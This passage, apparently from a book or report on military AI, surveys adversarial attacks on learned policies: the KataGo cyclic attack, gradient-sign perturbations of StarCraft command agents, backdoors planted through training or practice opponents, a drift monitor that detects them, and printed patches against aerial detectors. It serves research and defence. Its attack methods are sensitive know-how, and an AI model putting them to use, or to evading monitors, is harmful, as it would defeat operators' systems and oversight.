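The masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker but almost never lost to the adversary. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. The observations were accurate, since the blocker was lying where the runner's inputs placed it, but the runner had a terrible rule for responding to that situation. Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner, which can ignore what it doesn't need, but it can hurt a trained network.

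The attack had limits. In a sumo game, a robot that falls first loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly in a version with four-legged robots, where 15 of the victim's inputs come from the opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that a policy becomes easier to attack as its opponent controls more of what it observes. That fits earlier work on image classifiers, but comparing two robot bodies is weak evidence for it.

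The team also trained the runner further against the adversary that had beaten it, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents, and one trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, more often than before. When the team repeated the attack on the retrained runners, it produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first, by lying down and tripping the runner. The retraining did remove the failure in which the runner collapsed by itself.

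### Training against a frozen KataGo

The robots were clumsy by human standards, so these results could be due to weak victims. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore chose the hardest target they could find.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public. Its network's two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. An older program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about 3% of the training used for the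 version that Wang and colleagues attacked.

KataGo also looks ahead before each move. It follows one line of possible moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet, and the network scores that position. Each such pass is a *visit*. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo examines roughly 4,000 future positions, and Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes it much stronger than the best human players.

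The team trained the adversary with a modified form of self-play that it calls *victim-play*. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to play like KataGo.

The adversary also looks ahead, but its search differs from the one used in self-play. In self-play, a program can predict the other side's replies with its own network because it is playing itself. In victim-play, the adversary's own network would predict KataGo's replies badly, so whenever the search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, the adversary takes the reply from KataGo's network. This simple version ignores KataGo's own search. A more exact version simulates that search too, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, which is 4,096 at the setting above. The team used the simple version for nearly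 everything.

Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, which were available because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history. When it won often enough, it moved to a later version. After reaching the latest version, it faced KataGo with increasing numbers of visits, up to 131,072.

The attackers needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but they didn't look at its weights. Wang and colleagues call this *gray-box* access. Anyone who can install a program on their own computer has this kind of access to it.

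The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, essentially on a technicality. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as a human might when the rest of the board is clearly settled. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the large area, so the adversary won with its corner. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

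The team closed the loophole with a fixed rule against passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. The team then ran the same attack on the repaired program. Training the second adversary took much more computation, 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of the team's estimate for KataGo's training. A GPU-day is one day's work by a V100, a graphics processor common in data centres. This time the adversary found a flaw in how KataGo evaluated the board.

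### The ring

The team calls the new strategy the *cyclic attack* and describes it on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. Finally, the adversary captures the whole ring, which is usually so large that KataGo loses the game at once.

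An amateur in KataGo's place would have little trouble defending the ring. The small group inside has few empty points around it and no way to escape, so the defender can capture it first and make the ring safe.

For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the ring, which is too late for anyone relying on it as a warning to act.

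The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. It used 600 visits a move itself, and letting it search further didn't help, which suggests that deep calculation has little to do with its success. KataGo did somewhat better when it searched more deeply, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a search that takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer. The 72% figure is rough because it comes from so few games, and the true rate could be below 60% or above 80%.

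Amateurs easily beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Normally, a Go player who can beat a strong opponent can also beat weaker ones. Wang and colleagues use losing to amateurs as their test of a real attack, because an adversary that also beat amateurs might simply be a better Go player than KataGo.

The adversary also played two other superhuman programs without further training, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player of its ability should win almost no games against such programs, and its search was predicting KataGo's replies even though it was playing a different opponent.

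Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games until he understood its strategy, then used it himself without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't control. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed-source program owned by the Chinese company Tencent.

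### Three defences and what they cost the attacker

Human players learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could teach a program to avoid it too. The group, which overlaps with Wang's, tried three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

The researchers measured how hard a program is to beat by the computing power (compute) needed to train an opponent that beats it. A copy of a program wins half its games against the original, so an attacker who uses the same method and as much compute as the defender can expect to win 50%. An attack reveals a real weakness when it uses much less compute than that or wins much more often. The figures below include all the compute used to train an adversary's predecessors. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training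 compute, so the original attack appears at 10% of that total instead of 14%.

| Defence | KataGo's visits | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
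| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| New network type | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo's developer had already begun using the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The original adversary's win rate against KataGo fell to almost zero, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a network that had practised on these positions and raised its win rate back to 47%. After KataGo had trained on such positions for a year, Tseng and colleagues produced another cyclic attacker that won 65% of its games.

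The developer added positions from this attacker to the training data in February 2024, and by May the attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%. The team then trained another adversary, starting from the 2023 one. This took only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo by then. The new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly larger, longer ring. In their summary of this defence, Tseng and colleagues put the restored win rate at 92%, which must refer to a lighter search. They also report that all the attacker's retraining since the original attack used 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.

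They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, predicting that it can take one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, far more than the 64 or so that the team considers enough for superhuman play. A KataGo developer commented under *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, that similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games and are harmless there because the superko rule almost never matters. He reported that the raw network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule.

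The second defence was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training, far more than in the official training. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games, at 256 visits, against the adversary it had trained on. The ninth version could also beat all eight earlier adversaries.

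But the defender couldn't reliably beat the next adversary, the ninth, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The team then trained a separate attacker that had seen none of the earlier rounds, as an outsider would have to. With less than 5% of the defender's training, this attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring of stones.

The nine rounds of hardening also weakened KataGo at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of games against the hardened one. That may be acceptable for a game program, but a combat policy hardened in the same way would lose more often to an enemy using ordinary tactics.

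The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The team made this change because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method breaks down when the group is large. The team estimated that the new program played at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not played it before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

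This counts strongly against the explanation from convolution, but the attack took a lot of compute. The adversary had already used 2,223 GPU-days of training, and its additional training took about 409 more. That addition alone was nearly three-quarters of the transformer's entire training, which was only 563 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better.

Mixing the two designs has produced more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and tested the network on 24 games from the original attack. The "attack probability" fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. These were old games, though, and KataGo's history suggests that old attacks are easier to resist than new ones.

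Self-play itself is the more likely cause. As the KataGo developer explained in his comment, rings seldom arise when strong programs play each other, so the network gets little practice with them. There are also an enormous number of variants, since the ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and the group inside may be dead, alive or undecided. A human learns the one idea they share, but the network seems to learn the variants more or less separately, so an attacker needs only one that it hasn't learned. Tseng and colleagues add that a program has little reason to explore such positions when its opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way. They suggest training against varied populations of opponents, as Heron did for Falco, as a possible remedy, but they didn't test it.

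More search helps, but how much depends on the flaw. The newly trained attacker that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't improve this. The gift attack also works less well against deeper search, which makes sense because the mistake becomes clear within two or three moves. Rings are harder to handle with search, because the capture may be dozens of moves away and the same faulty network guides which lines to search further. To win most of its games against the strongest cyclic attackers, KataGo needed a larger increase in search than it would have needed against a copy of itself.

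### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly focused on finding weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) counts the KataGo attack among the methods that need a lot of computation, because it combines reinforcement learning with computationally intensive tree search. The paper describes an alternative, MADRID, that searches directly for situations in which a given policy performs badly, without training an opponent. That would make it attractive for routine testing. To exploit such a situation, an enemy would still have to find a way to bring it about.

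*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with games in which both players can do badly together. In one, the players collect coins, and a simple adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by refusing to collect any, which also ruined its own. This reveals nothing about the victim. The proposed method restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense for a player with its own interests. These adversaries found real weaknesses, and policies that trained against them held up better under attack. In war, too, an enemy could hurt a force in ways that would do the enemy too much harm to be worthwhile. However, the experiments used very small games.

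According to KataGo's training site, the official run began moving to transformer networks in August 2026, and by the autumn its strongest rated network was a transformer. The site's list of updates includes gains in strength and efficiency but nothing about cyclic attacks. The new networks may well resist the known attacks, but nobody seems to have published results on whether they would resist an adversary trained specifically against them.

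No defense has been shown to fully protect Go programs from these attacks. Attacks have become harder in some ways, especially against a program that has time to search, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their arms race between attacker and defender, finding attacks used 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so a more efficient way of finding attacks would also help the defender.

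### From the board to combat

Tseng and colleagues treat Go as an easy case for defending a program against adversaries. Both players see the whole board, a stone can go on at most 361 points, and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Go programs are also far better than people, which is rarely true of the policies in a weapon. The researchers argue that if good defences fail even in Go, defending systems that do open-ended real-world tasks will probably be harder still. A combat policy has to cope with hidden enemies and unreliable sensors, and its opponent controls many more of its inputs than a Go player does.

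But the attackers could play the victim as often as they wanted, which an enemy in wartime may not be able to do. Even the robot attack, which took little compute, used 20 million time steps. In AlphaDogfight, where Falco chose about ten actions a second and fights lasted at most 300 seconds, that would be about 6,700 full-length fights against the same unchanging agent. An air force will not get that many chances in the air, and it would lose aircraft in most of the early fights.

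An enemy who obtains a copy can practise in a simulator instead. Enemies regularly recover copies from weapons that fly into their territory and fail to explode, as with the unencrypted modules in Zaporizhzhia. An export customer or an employee could also pass one on. The enemy then has gray-box access, which was all Wang and colleagues needed.

The rules of Go fully define the game, so an attack that works in practice also works in a match. Someone with a captured drone must also simulate its sensors, its flight and the landscape accurately enough for the attack to work in the field. The most delicate attacks, such as the blocker's odd postures, should therefore be hard to transfer to real machines. An attack that exploits a crude mistake, such as neglecting an encirclement, would still work with a much less accurate simulation.

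An enemy without a copy of the system could watch it in action for months, train an imitation, and develop attacks against the imitation. The Go results suggest that an automated attack developed this way would be much less effective against the real system, since the adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo won only 3.5% and 6.1% against two related programs. Those were complete programs with the same kind of training, and they were probably more similar to KataGo than an imitation built from scattered observations would be to a drone.

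Pelrine's results are more worrying for a force that relies on secrecy. He needed many automated games to learn the trick, but once people understood the ring, they could use it without running more, even against programs they could not copy, such as FineArt. The same might happen with combat policies if different countries train them by similar methods. Two companies' dogfighting agents had already independently learned the same head-on attack in a shared simulator. Combat systems probably differ from each other more than Go programs, which mostly follow a single published design, so a trick would be less likely to work on many of them. But secrecy helps most in preventing the first discovery of a weakness, and much less once the enemy knows roughly what to try.

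The defender also has some advantages. Training a program to beat a known attack took little compute in every experiment, so a force that notices what the enemy is doing can repair its policy if it can update the weapons in the field and somebody recorded the defeat. A person may also notice an attack before the program does. In the Go games, any amateur looking at the board could have saved the ring, while someone watching only KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would have seen 99%. Such supervision needs a person who can follow the situation directly and has time to step in. Staff officers reviewing a plan over an hour could do this, but nobody could for an aircraft that chooses an action every tenth of a second. Deeper search would also be too slow, because the settings that helped KataGo most took far longer than a dogfight lasts.

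The owner of a policy also has better access to it than any enemy, and can attack it first. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before, though enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. An adversary with about a tenth of KataGo's training found it. Before accepting a combat policy, an air force could require the contractor to run the same test and report how much training it took to produce an opponent that wins half the time. The public accounts of the X-62A's agents don't include this figure.

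## Attacks on simulated command-and-control agents

The Go program KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, so its opponents could mislead it only through legal moves. A program that commands troops receives information about the battle through sensors and radio links, and an enemy who breaks into those can alter that information.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues at Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory tested how much damage a slight change could do to agents commanding armies in StarCraft II. Army researchers had adapted this commercial strategy game to prototype an assistant that would recommend plans to a commander.

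### Two battles in StarCraft

The agent led the Blue side in two scenarios. In TigerClaw, which Army experts wrote at a course for captains, Blue attacks across a dry riverbed with only two usable crossings. In NTC, set on the terrain around Fort Irwin in California, Blue defends. Red follows a fixed script in both.

At each step the agent receives a 256-by-256-pixel map image showing the terrain and both sides' units, and a list of 287 numbers, such as the units' health. It commands five groups: aircraft, tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars and scouts. It can leave a group alone or order it to attack towards one of nine areas of the map. The agent gains 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and loses 10 for each Blue unit lost. In TigerClaw, it also gains 10 points for every unit that crosses the riverbed and loses 10 for every unit that retreats over it.

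The team trained agents with two standard methods. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, while A3C has many copies of the agent learn in parallel and pool their updates. The PPO agents played about 134,000 battles and the A3C agents about 376,000.

### Why chosen noise beats random noise

The simulated attacker intercepts the map and the numbers and alters them slightly before they reach the agent. He knows the network's weights, so he can calculate which way to push each input:

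x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the true observation, and L measures how far the network's output is from the order it originally preferred. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising each input would increase or decrease L. The attack then moves every input by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the preferred order less likely.

Suppose the agent scores the left crossing at 2.00 and the right crossing at 1.98, and picks the higher score. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and raising any one pixel by a full unit would change the gap between the scores by 0.001, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. The map has 65,536 pixels. If the attacker shifts each of them by only 0.001, always in the direction that favours the right crossing, the gap changes by

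65,536 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.066

and the right crossing now leads by about 0.046. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, because the typical sum of n random pushes grows only with the square root of n. The square root of 65,536 is 256, so the gap typically changes by 256 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00026, nearly 80 times too little to flip the order.

A real network isn't linear like this, but it often behaves almost linearly over small changes. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) relied on this near-linearity in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, when they first attacked learned policies this way, in four Atari games. Changing each pixel by 0.001 often cut a policy's score by half or more.

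Switching once between two equally good crossings does Blue little harm. But the attacker can reverse the choice at each step, so that the tanks keep changing direction and never cross. A larger disturbance can also make the agent rank a clearly bad order highest.

### What happened to Blue

In most tests, the agent's median reward fell steeply at ε = 0.05 and 0.08. Dabholkar and colleagues considered 0.1 the best compromise between damage and concealment. At that level in TigerClaw, the PPO agent's aircraft, which it needed to win, ended the battle with 2% of their health on average, while Red's aircraft kept 77%. Ten steps into one battle, the disturbance changed the agent's most likely order from an attack towards the bottom centre of the map to one towards the right. The most common false orders sent units to areas with no enemy, and units often moved back and forth around a single spot.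 In NTC, Blue withdrew instead of pursuing Red, so it suffered only slightly more damage than usual but let most of Red's force survive.

Almost all the harm at small values of ε came through the map image. Altering only the 287 numbers did little.

The A3C agent in TigerClaw barely reacted to the attack, even above 0.1, but it was also a much weaker commander than the PPO agent. To find out whether the training method explained this, the team stopped training a PPO agent early, when it was about as weak. The disturbance rarely changed that agent's orders either. This is a poor kind of robustness, like that of the masked runner that ignored its opponent's position, because an agent that hardly responds to its observations also makes little use of accurate ones.

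The results show that someone who controls a well-trained agent's inputs can ruin its play. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary battlefield noise, which Dabholkar and colleagues also raise as a concern. The team didn't measure rewards under random noise. It did sample random disturbances around one observation, and these changed the fully trained agent's output more than the weak agents', but that doesn't establish how many battles an agent would lose because of noise. An ε of 0.1 is also 100 times the change that often sufficed in Atari. If the map's pixels run from 0 to 1, it is a tenth of the range from black to white, which an attentive operator might notice.

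However, the team used a method that takes little compute and pushes the agent away from its preferred order without looking for the worst alternative. A more patient attacker could probably do more harm with less noise. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) describes how to rank which inputs and moments in a strategic game are most worth attacking, so that designers can find them before attackers do.

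Existing defences are mostly for simpler games. According to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), early attempts to train Atari policies on altered observations made them only slightly more robust. Later researchers used randomised smoothing, which bases each decision on many noisy copies of an observation, to guarantee a minimum level of performance against disturbances below a set size. Nobody seems to have published a test of these defences on the Army's scenarios or an independent replication of the attack.

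### Opponents who see little or nothing

An adversarial policy needs no access to the victim's sensors. In SUB-PLAY, Ma and colleagues' attack on teams with frozen policies, the attacker controls prey that try to escape a team of slower, trained predators. The prey see only part of the field, but the formal model assumes the predators see all of it, so the problem is easier to analyse than a battle in which both sides have a limited view.

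The researchers hid predators from the prey at random, beyond a certain distance, or inside a forest. The predators' performance, which combined how often they caught prey and how often they collided with it, fell to 52%, 56% and 59% of the baseline respectively. But the baseline prey moved in a straight line until it hit something, and almost any sensible prey would do better.

Comparing trained prey is more informative. In one setting, two prey faced three predators, each with a 25% chance of being hidden. The predators caught the baseline prey in 90% of episodes and prey trained by self-play in 92%. An earlier attack method reduced the catch rate to 78%, and SUB-PLAY reduced it to 58%. SUB-PLAY's training took on average about 2% as long as the predators' training.

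The prey did almost as well when they could not see the predators at all, with a catch rate of 64% compared with 63% with a full view. They had learned to run to different edges of the map at top speed, which doesn't require knowing where the predators are. Against hand-written predators, the same behaviour raised the catch rate from 26% to 31%, so its success did depend on weaknesses in the trained team. Still, the trained predators remained better at catching prey than the hand-written ones, and they did not collapse as KataGo did.

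Mixing several policies helped as a defence only if the attacker hadn't trained against all of them. When the attacker had trained against a third of them, the attack ranged from 43% weaker to 10% stronger, depending on the setting. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this kind of attack to use agents that belong to neither side. In tests that included StarCraft II, simple retraining wasn't a good defence, and an existing countermeasure called CAMP had no effect.

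### A trigger planted in training

A *backdoor* is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a policy. The policy plays normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears, then plays badly. In early backdoor attacks, the attacker had to alter the victim's observations to produce the trigger. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) showed that an opponent could activate the backdoor with its own legal moves.

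Their imagined attacker is a dishonest supplier who delivers a finished policy. The network has learned to imitate two players, a competent one and one that fails as quickly as possible. It switches from the first to the second when the opponent behaves in a certain brief, inconspicuous way. The team tested this in simulated robot contests like those in which the blocker had beaten the runner by lying down, running 1,000 games for each setting.

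| Game | Clean policy's wins | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

An acceptance trial would have found nothing in the first three games, since differences of about one percentage point are well within chance over 1,000 games. The results in Sumo might have aroused suspicion. The trigger didn't always give the opponent victory. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the victim's losses fell from 52% to 21% and most triggered games ended in a tie. A tie would suit an enemy who only wants to stop an attack, but not one who needs to win.

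Training the policy further on normal games, the obvious remedy, raised the triggered win rate by 7 to 15 points in three of the games and lowered it by 5 in the fourth. Longer training made no real difference. Normal games seldom contain the trigger, so the extra training hardly changes the policy's response to it.

Later attacks need less access. *BAFFLE* (2022) hides a backdoor in a stored dataset that others use to train their policies. In *BLAST* (2025), corrupting one member of a team is enough to make the whole team lose, and an opposing unit's movements trigger the attack. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker need only persuade the victim's developers to train against an opponent the attacker has built. This opponent plays normally most of the time but covertly rewards the learner for picking up a bad habit. In three Atari games, the trigger worked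 between 31% and 91% of the time, most reliably against networks with a longer memory. Further training against normal players reduced one success rate only from 83% to 70%. Australia's defence department funded part of the work, and one of the researchers works for the country's defence science organisation.

The most promising defence so far ignores the trigger and monitors the policy's output. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, record the average probability μ that a policy gives each action in clean runs, and its standard deviation σ. During use, their software computes a drift score from the current probabilities p:

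drift = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of ((p − μ)/σ)²

If an action normally has a probability of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.50 adds 8 to the score. When the score stays high for several steps, the software replaces some of the policy's actions with typical ones from the clean runs. When the team repeated the robot experiment, the trigger cut the victim's win rate in the four-legged version of Run to Goal from 49.9% to 18.8%. With the software running, the win rate returned to 49.7%.

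That is a strong result, and it also confirms that another group can reproduce the original attack. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration, and new opponents appear constantly in a war. They also haven't tested the guard against an attacker who designs the backdoor to keep drift low.

### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Before the battle | During the battle |
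|---|---|---|
| Altered observations | The network, or a similar one trained on the same task | Continuous control of the data reaching the agent |
| Adversarial policy | Extensive practice against the policy or a copy | Manoeuvre only |
| Backdoor in a supplied policy | Control of the training | Manoeuvre only |
| Backdoor through a practice opponent | A place for that opponent in the training | Manoeuvre only |

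Of these attacks, altering observations is the least realistic way to defeat a command agent. The attacker may not need to steal the network, because Huang and colleagues found that disturbances calculated on one policy often harmed another trained for the same game, though less severely. But the attacker must keep access to the victim's computers or communications throughout the battle. Anyone with that much control could delete a tank company from the map, or feed the staff false intelligence, without calculating any gradients. Subtle noise is useful mainly when somebody is checking the data. Even then, the smallest Atari disturbances disappear when the picture is stored in the usual 256 levels of brightness, so the attacker would have to insert them after that step. Huang and colleagues also fooled a Pong policy by changing a few pixels a great deal, which created a false ball. An attacker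 can do something similar to a camera with a physical decoy, without any access to the network.

The main difficulty with an adversarial policy is training it enough. The StarCraft agents would probably be easy to exploit because they trained only against scripted opponents, but Dabholkar and colleagues did not try changing Red's tactics.

A backdoor attacker needs patience and access to the supply chain. A government that buys a finished policy from abroad gives the supplier all the access that Wang, Javed and colleagues assumed. One that trains its own policies is exposed through any outside data and practice opponents it uses. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding non-malicious opponents to the training didn't remove the backdoor. However, their malicious opponent had to keep track of its score and switch between behaviours, which takes more than a plain neural network. Refusing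 practice opponents that come with their own program code would block this version of the attack, at least until someone finds a way to hide those functions in the network's weights.

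## Eight Marines against a trained sensor, and decoys in Ukraine

An enemy who can't reach a system's network, training data or communications can still approach its sensors in a form the system never learned to recognise. Eight US Marines did this to a DARPA sensor without using any computing power. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the episode in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* relays his account.

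The sensor came from Squad X, a programme that aimed, among other things, to warn an infantry squad when people were approaching. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to give the system examples to learn from. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the robot undetected would win. Phil Root, a senior DARPA official, told Scharre that eight Marines took part and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he advanced.

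A typical detector scores each part of an image for "person" and reports a person when the score passes a threshold. Training raises the score for whatever distinguished people from their surroundings in the examples, and in these examples the people were walking. A somersaulting man has neither an upright outline nor a stride. He was in full view, so a human sentry would have noticed him at once. The box and the tree are weaker evidence of a flaw specific to machines, because either might fool a sentry too, at least while it kept still.

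Distribution shift, the gap between training and use, usually arises by accident, but the Marines sought it deliberately. If they were the same Marines who had walked in front of the sensor all week, they also knew exactly what its training examples lacked. An enemy would have to guess, but could easily guess that a sensor built to detect people was trained mostly on people walking.

The story is weak evidence because it describes one test as Root remembered it, without published data on the detector's threshold or false alarms. A detector with a high threshold raises few false alarms but misses more people. Eight misses could also be due to chance. If the system had a 31% probability of detecting each approach, it would still miss eight in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). And some of the Marines moved in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts. Scharre told Task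 & Purpose that the result doesn't indicate what such systems could do in 2023. A detector trained on millions of varied photographs would probably be better at detecting a somersaulting person. His broader point, that people in a war keep inventing things no training set contains, doesn't depend on this test.

### Printed patterns

The Marines relied on guesswork, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate a disguise. An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that lowers a detector's score for the object it sits on. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, describe the usual procedure. A computer pastes a trial patch P into photographs of cars, runs the detector on them, and adjusts the patch's colours step by step to reduce

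L(P) = max S + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Here max S is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. NPS penalises colours a printer can't reproduce, and TV penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points. The weights δ and γ set how much each penalty counts. The computer also rotates, resizes and brightens the patch at random during the search, so the result doesn't depend on one view.

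The smoothness penalty had a large effect on how well the patches worked. In simulated tests of patches placed around a car, a patch made without the penalty cut the detector's confidence by 33%. With γ at 1 the cut was 81%, and with γ at 40, which smoothed the patch almost to a single colour, it was 47%.

The attacker in the StarCraft experiments could calculate a new disturbance for every step, but a printed patch stays the same whatever the camera's height and angle. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much this weakens the attack in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. In simulation, patches each fitted to a single image defeated a vehicle recogniser in all 24 test images, while one printable patch used for every vehicle and height succeeded in 42% of them.

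Distance weakens the attack even more. If a decal two metres wide consists of 256 by 256 printed squares, and each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide. Each pixel averages a block of roughly seven by seven squares, so most of the fine pattern disappears before the recogniser receives the image. In simulated views from nearly overhead, the success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 18% at 30 to 40 metres, and to 4% above 50 metres.

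Most of the striking demonstrations took place at close range. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that in 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a 40-centimetre patch that, when placed on the torso, cut a person detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 100% to 25.5%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports its strongest results at 1 to 1.5 metres, a distance at which a soldier would have more urgent concerns than being detected by a camera.

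Aerial tests of adversarial patches have produced conflicting results. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Mojave Desert, mostly from 400 feet, and found the printed patches "entirely ineffective". But their detectors weren't tuned to the site, glare and dust interfered with both the patches and the detectors, and the team judged some of the footage by eye.

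Woo and Lee reach the opposite conclusion. They report that patches on the roofs of real cars, viewed from about 40 and 60 metres, reduced a detector's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. The attackers had full access to the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. Woo and Lee credit the table of physical results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may not be new. The physical tests also did not include cars with a random pattern on the roof. In the simulated tests, a random roof patch cut confidence by 29% and an optimised one by 73%, so a good part of the effect on the real cars may have come from simply covering the roof.

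Shrestha and colleagues found a more severe form of the same problem. In their simulated attacks on object detectors, the mere presence of a decal accounted for half to nine-tenths of the apparent success. They also printed their decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying heights of about 21 to 49 metres. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. By the same calculation as for the Marines, 21 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, so the test can't rule out the 12.1% the simulation predicted. The only success came at a closer distance, outside the range the team had simulated.

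These tests suggest that a printed pattern is a real threat to a camera a few metres away but unreliable against a drone at 50 metres or more. Better cameras would help the attacker, because a sharper image preserves more of the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues add that a calculated pattern is only worth the trouble if it works better than simpler tricks, such as covering the object with a plastic sheet.

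### What DARPA's programmes left behind

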